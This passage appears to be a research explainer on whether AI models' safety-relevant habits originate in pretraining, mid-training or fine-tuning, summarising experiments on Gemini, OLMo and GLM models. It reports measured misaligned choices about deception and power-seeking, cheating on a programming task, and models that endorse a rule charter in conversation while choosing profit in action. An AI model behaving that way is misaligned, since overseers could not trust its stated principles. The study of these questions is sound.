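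The design has serious limits. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers did only one per condition and estimated uncertainty by varying the wording of the questions instead. Choosing between two options is very different from acting as an agent. Training included no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about misuse and toxicity, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power, so those examples did little to directly counter pretraining's effect on the behaviour being tested.

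It's also unclear how early the text has to come. Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base-model training and got 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, nearly as low as the 13.2% from adding them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), by Julian Minder and colleagues, appended moral reflections to 10% of pretraining documents. In 1.7-billion-parameter models given the same SFT, doing this from the start of pretraining reduced the average success rate of adversarial prompts by 63%, to 1.7%. A later abstract on the website of MATS, a research fellowship, reports that in models of up to three billion parameters, adding the reflections only at the end gave weaker results. The advantage of starting early also grew with the amount of pretraining.

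These findings may differ because one team measured choices between two options and the other used measures such as adherence to a written set of principles. Because of this disagreement, researchers interpreting a removal test can't yet assume that a latent disposition dates from early pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, text added just before fine-tuning had almost as much effect.

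### What the SFT-only Gemini models leave open

Google DeepMind approached the question by leaving out the later stages of training instead. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on Gemini's own data, then compared them with the released models. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, cheating on a programming task, and responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models scored very similarly to the released ones on all of these tests.

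Google DeepMind credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT" for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. Both models in each comparison had the same pretraining and had been through SFT, so the experiment can't show how much each stage contributed. Suppose a released model and its SFT-only version both give an unsafe answer 20% of the time. The pretrained model might already have had that tendency, or SFT might have produced all of it, and both scores would be 20% in either case. A reader of the post asked for a breakdown by stage.

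Testing the pretrained model directly would help only if it could act as an assistant. Otherwise, separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning would require changing one stage at a time, as in the crossovers. The teacher-replacement runs did half of this by changing the teacher while keeping Gemini 3 Flash's base model fixed.

The comparison doesn't fully exclude reinforcement learning as an origin either. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher model has it, for example from reinforcement learning. If older Gemini models wrote some of the SFT responses, a trait that arrives through SFT today could have started in an older model's reinforcement learning. One reader proposed another explanation, that Google's safety reinforcement learning may have little effect. The researchers also caution that the result may not hold for future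 versions of Gemini.

### When neither stage is the answer

Asking whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or fine-tuning assumes that their contributions can be separated, which is often impossible if earlier training supplies several possible behaviours and fine-tuning selects one.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of five ships to send on a fictional trading run. The researchers mid-trained one group of models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

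With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of roughly 110 billion parameters, the charter group followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, and the profit group chose profit in 92%. The fine-tuning examples were equally compatible with both motives, so mid-training determined which one the model followed. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the charter group followed the charter only 13% of the time.

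How much of the charter-following comes from mid-training depends on the fine-tuning examples. With the ambiguous examples, switching from profit documents to charter documents raises charter-following by at least 82 percentage points, from 8% or less to 90%. With the 2% of conflicting examples, the same switch can't raise it by more than 13 points, because it reaches only 13% even with charter documents. Both figures are correct, and there's no reason to prefer one as the true contribution of mid-training.

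A leave-out test would give different results for the two models. In the model that follows the charter, deleting any few hundred of the ambiguous examples should change little, because the remaining ones have the same effect. In the other model, deleting the 164 conflicting examples should bring charter-following back from 13% to about 90%, while deleting 164 examples at random would remove only about three of the conflicting ones. The charter group had the same mid-training in both cases, so mid-training was part of what Mackie calls the causal field. Whether a behaviour survives removal therefore depends partly on the rest of the fine-tuning data, even when the behaviour's content came from an earlier stage.

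Fine-tuning on the conflicting examples didn't erase what the models had learned, either. The charter group still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. An experimenter who only asked the models about their principles would have concluded that the behaviour survived, even though it had nearly disappeared from their choices of ships.

Some parts of the charter depended more on one stage than the other. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which the dispatcher followed five of the charter's seven rules. Models without the charter documents learned those five rules just as well, so they didn't need mid-training for them. For the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For a Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. They also tried reinforcement learning in place of SFT on the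 ambiguous task, using a newer Gemma model. The advantage from charter documents shrank from 34 points to 8 when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

These results come from an invented task with only two motives, and the instruction-tuning stage was much shorter than a commercial one. A habit such as giving liberal answers to political questions has far more possible sources. But if the effects of two training stages can be this hard to separate when the researchers wrote all the relevant documents themselves, they probably aren't easy to separate in OLMo 3 or Gemini.

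For a developer who wants a habit gone from the next release, it's usually more useful to ask which change to the data would remove it than where it came from. A replacement test checks this directly. Google DeepMind's researchers could stop a model from doubting the date by changing the responses to a few hundred prompts, without establishing where the doubt began. For a habit like validating feelings, which SFT seems to have taught but Rosser and Lee couldn't filter out, replacing responses would be a more promising next step than further research into the habit's origin.

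A developer who plans to release a model's weights has a different problem, because users can fine-tune the model further. The developer needs to know whether the behaviour is still latent after being suppressed. They can test this by fine-tuning the model on harmless, unrelated data and checking whether the behaviour returns, as the biological knowledge did after circuit breaking. If it returns, changing the pretraining data may be worth the cost.

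A developer switching to a new base model needs a crossover experiment to learn whether the old fine-tuning data will produce the same habit in the new model. To find out whether a dataset can introduce a habit by itself, researchers have to use it to train a base model that doesn't already tend toward the habit. Deleting examples from the original run answers neither question.
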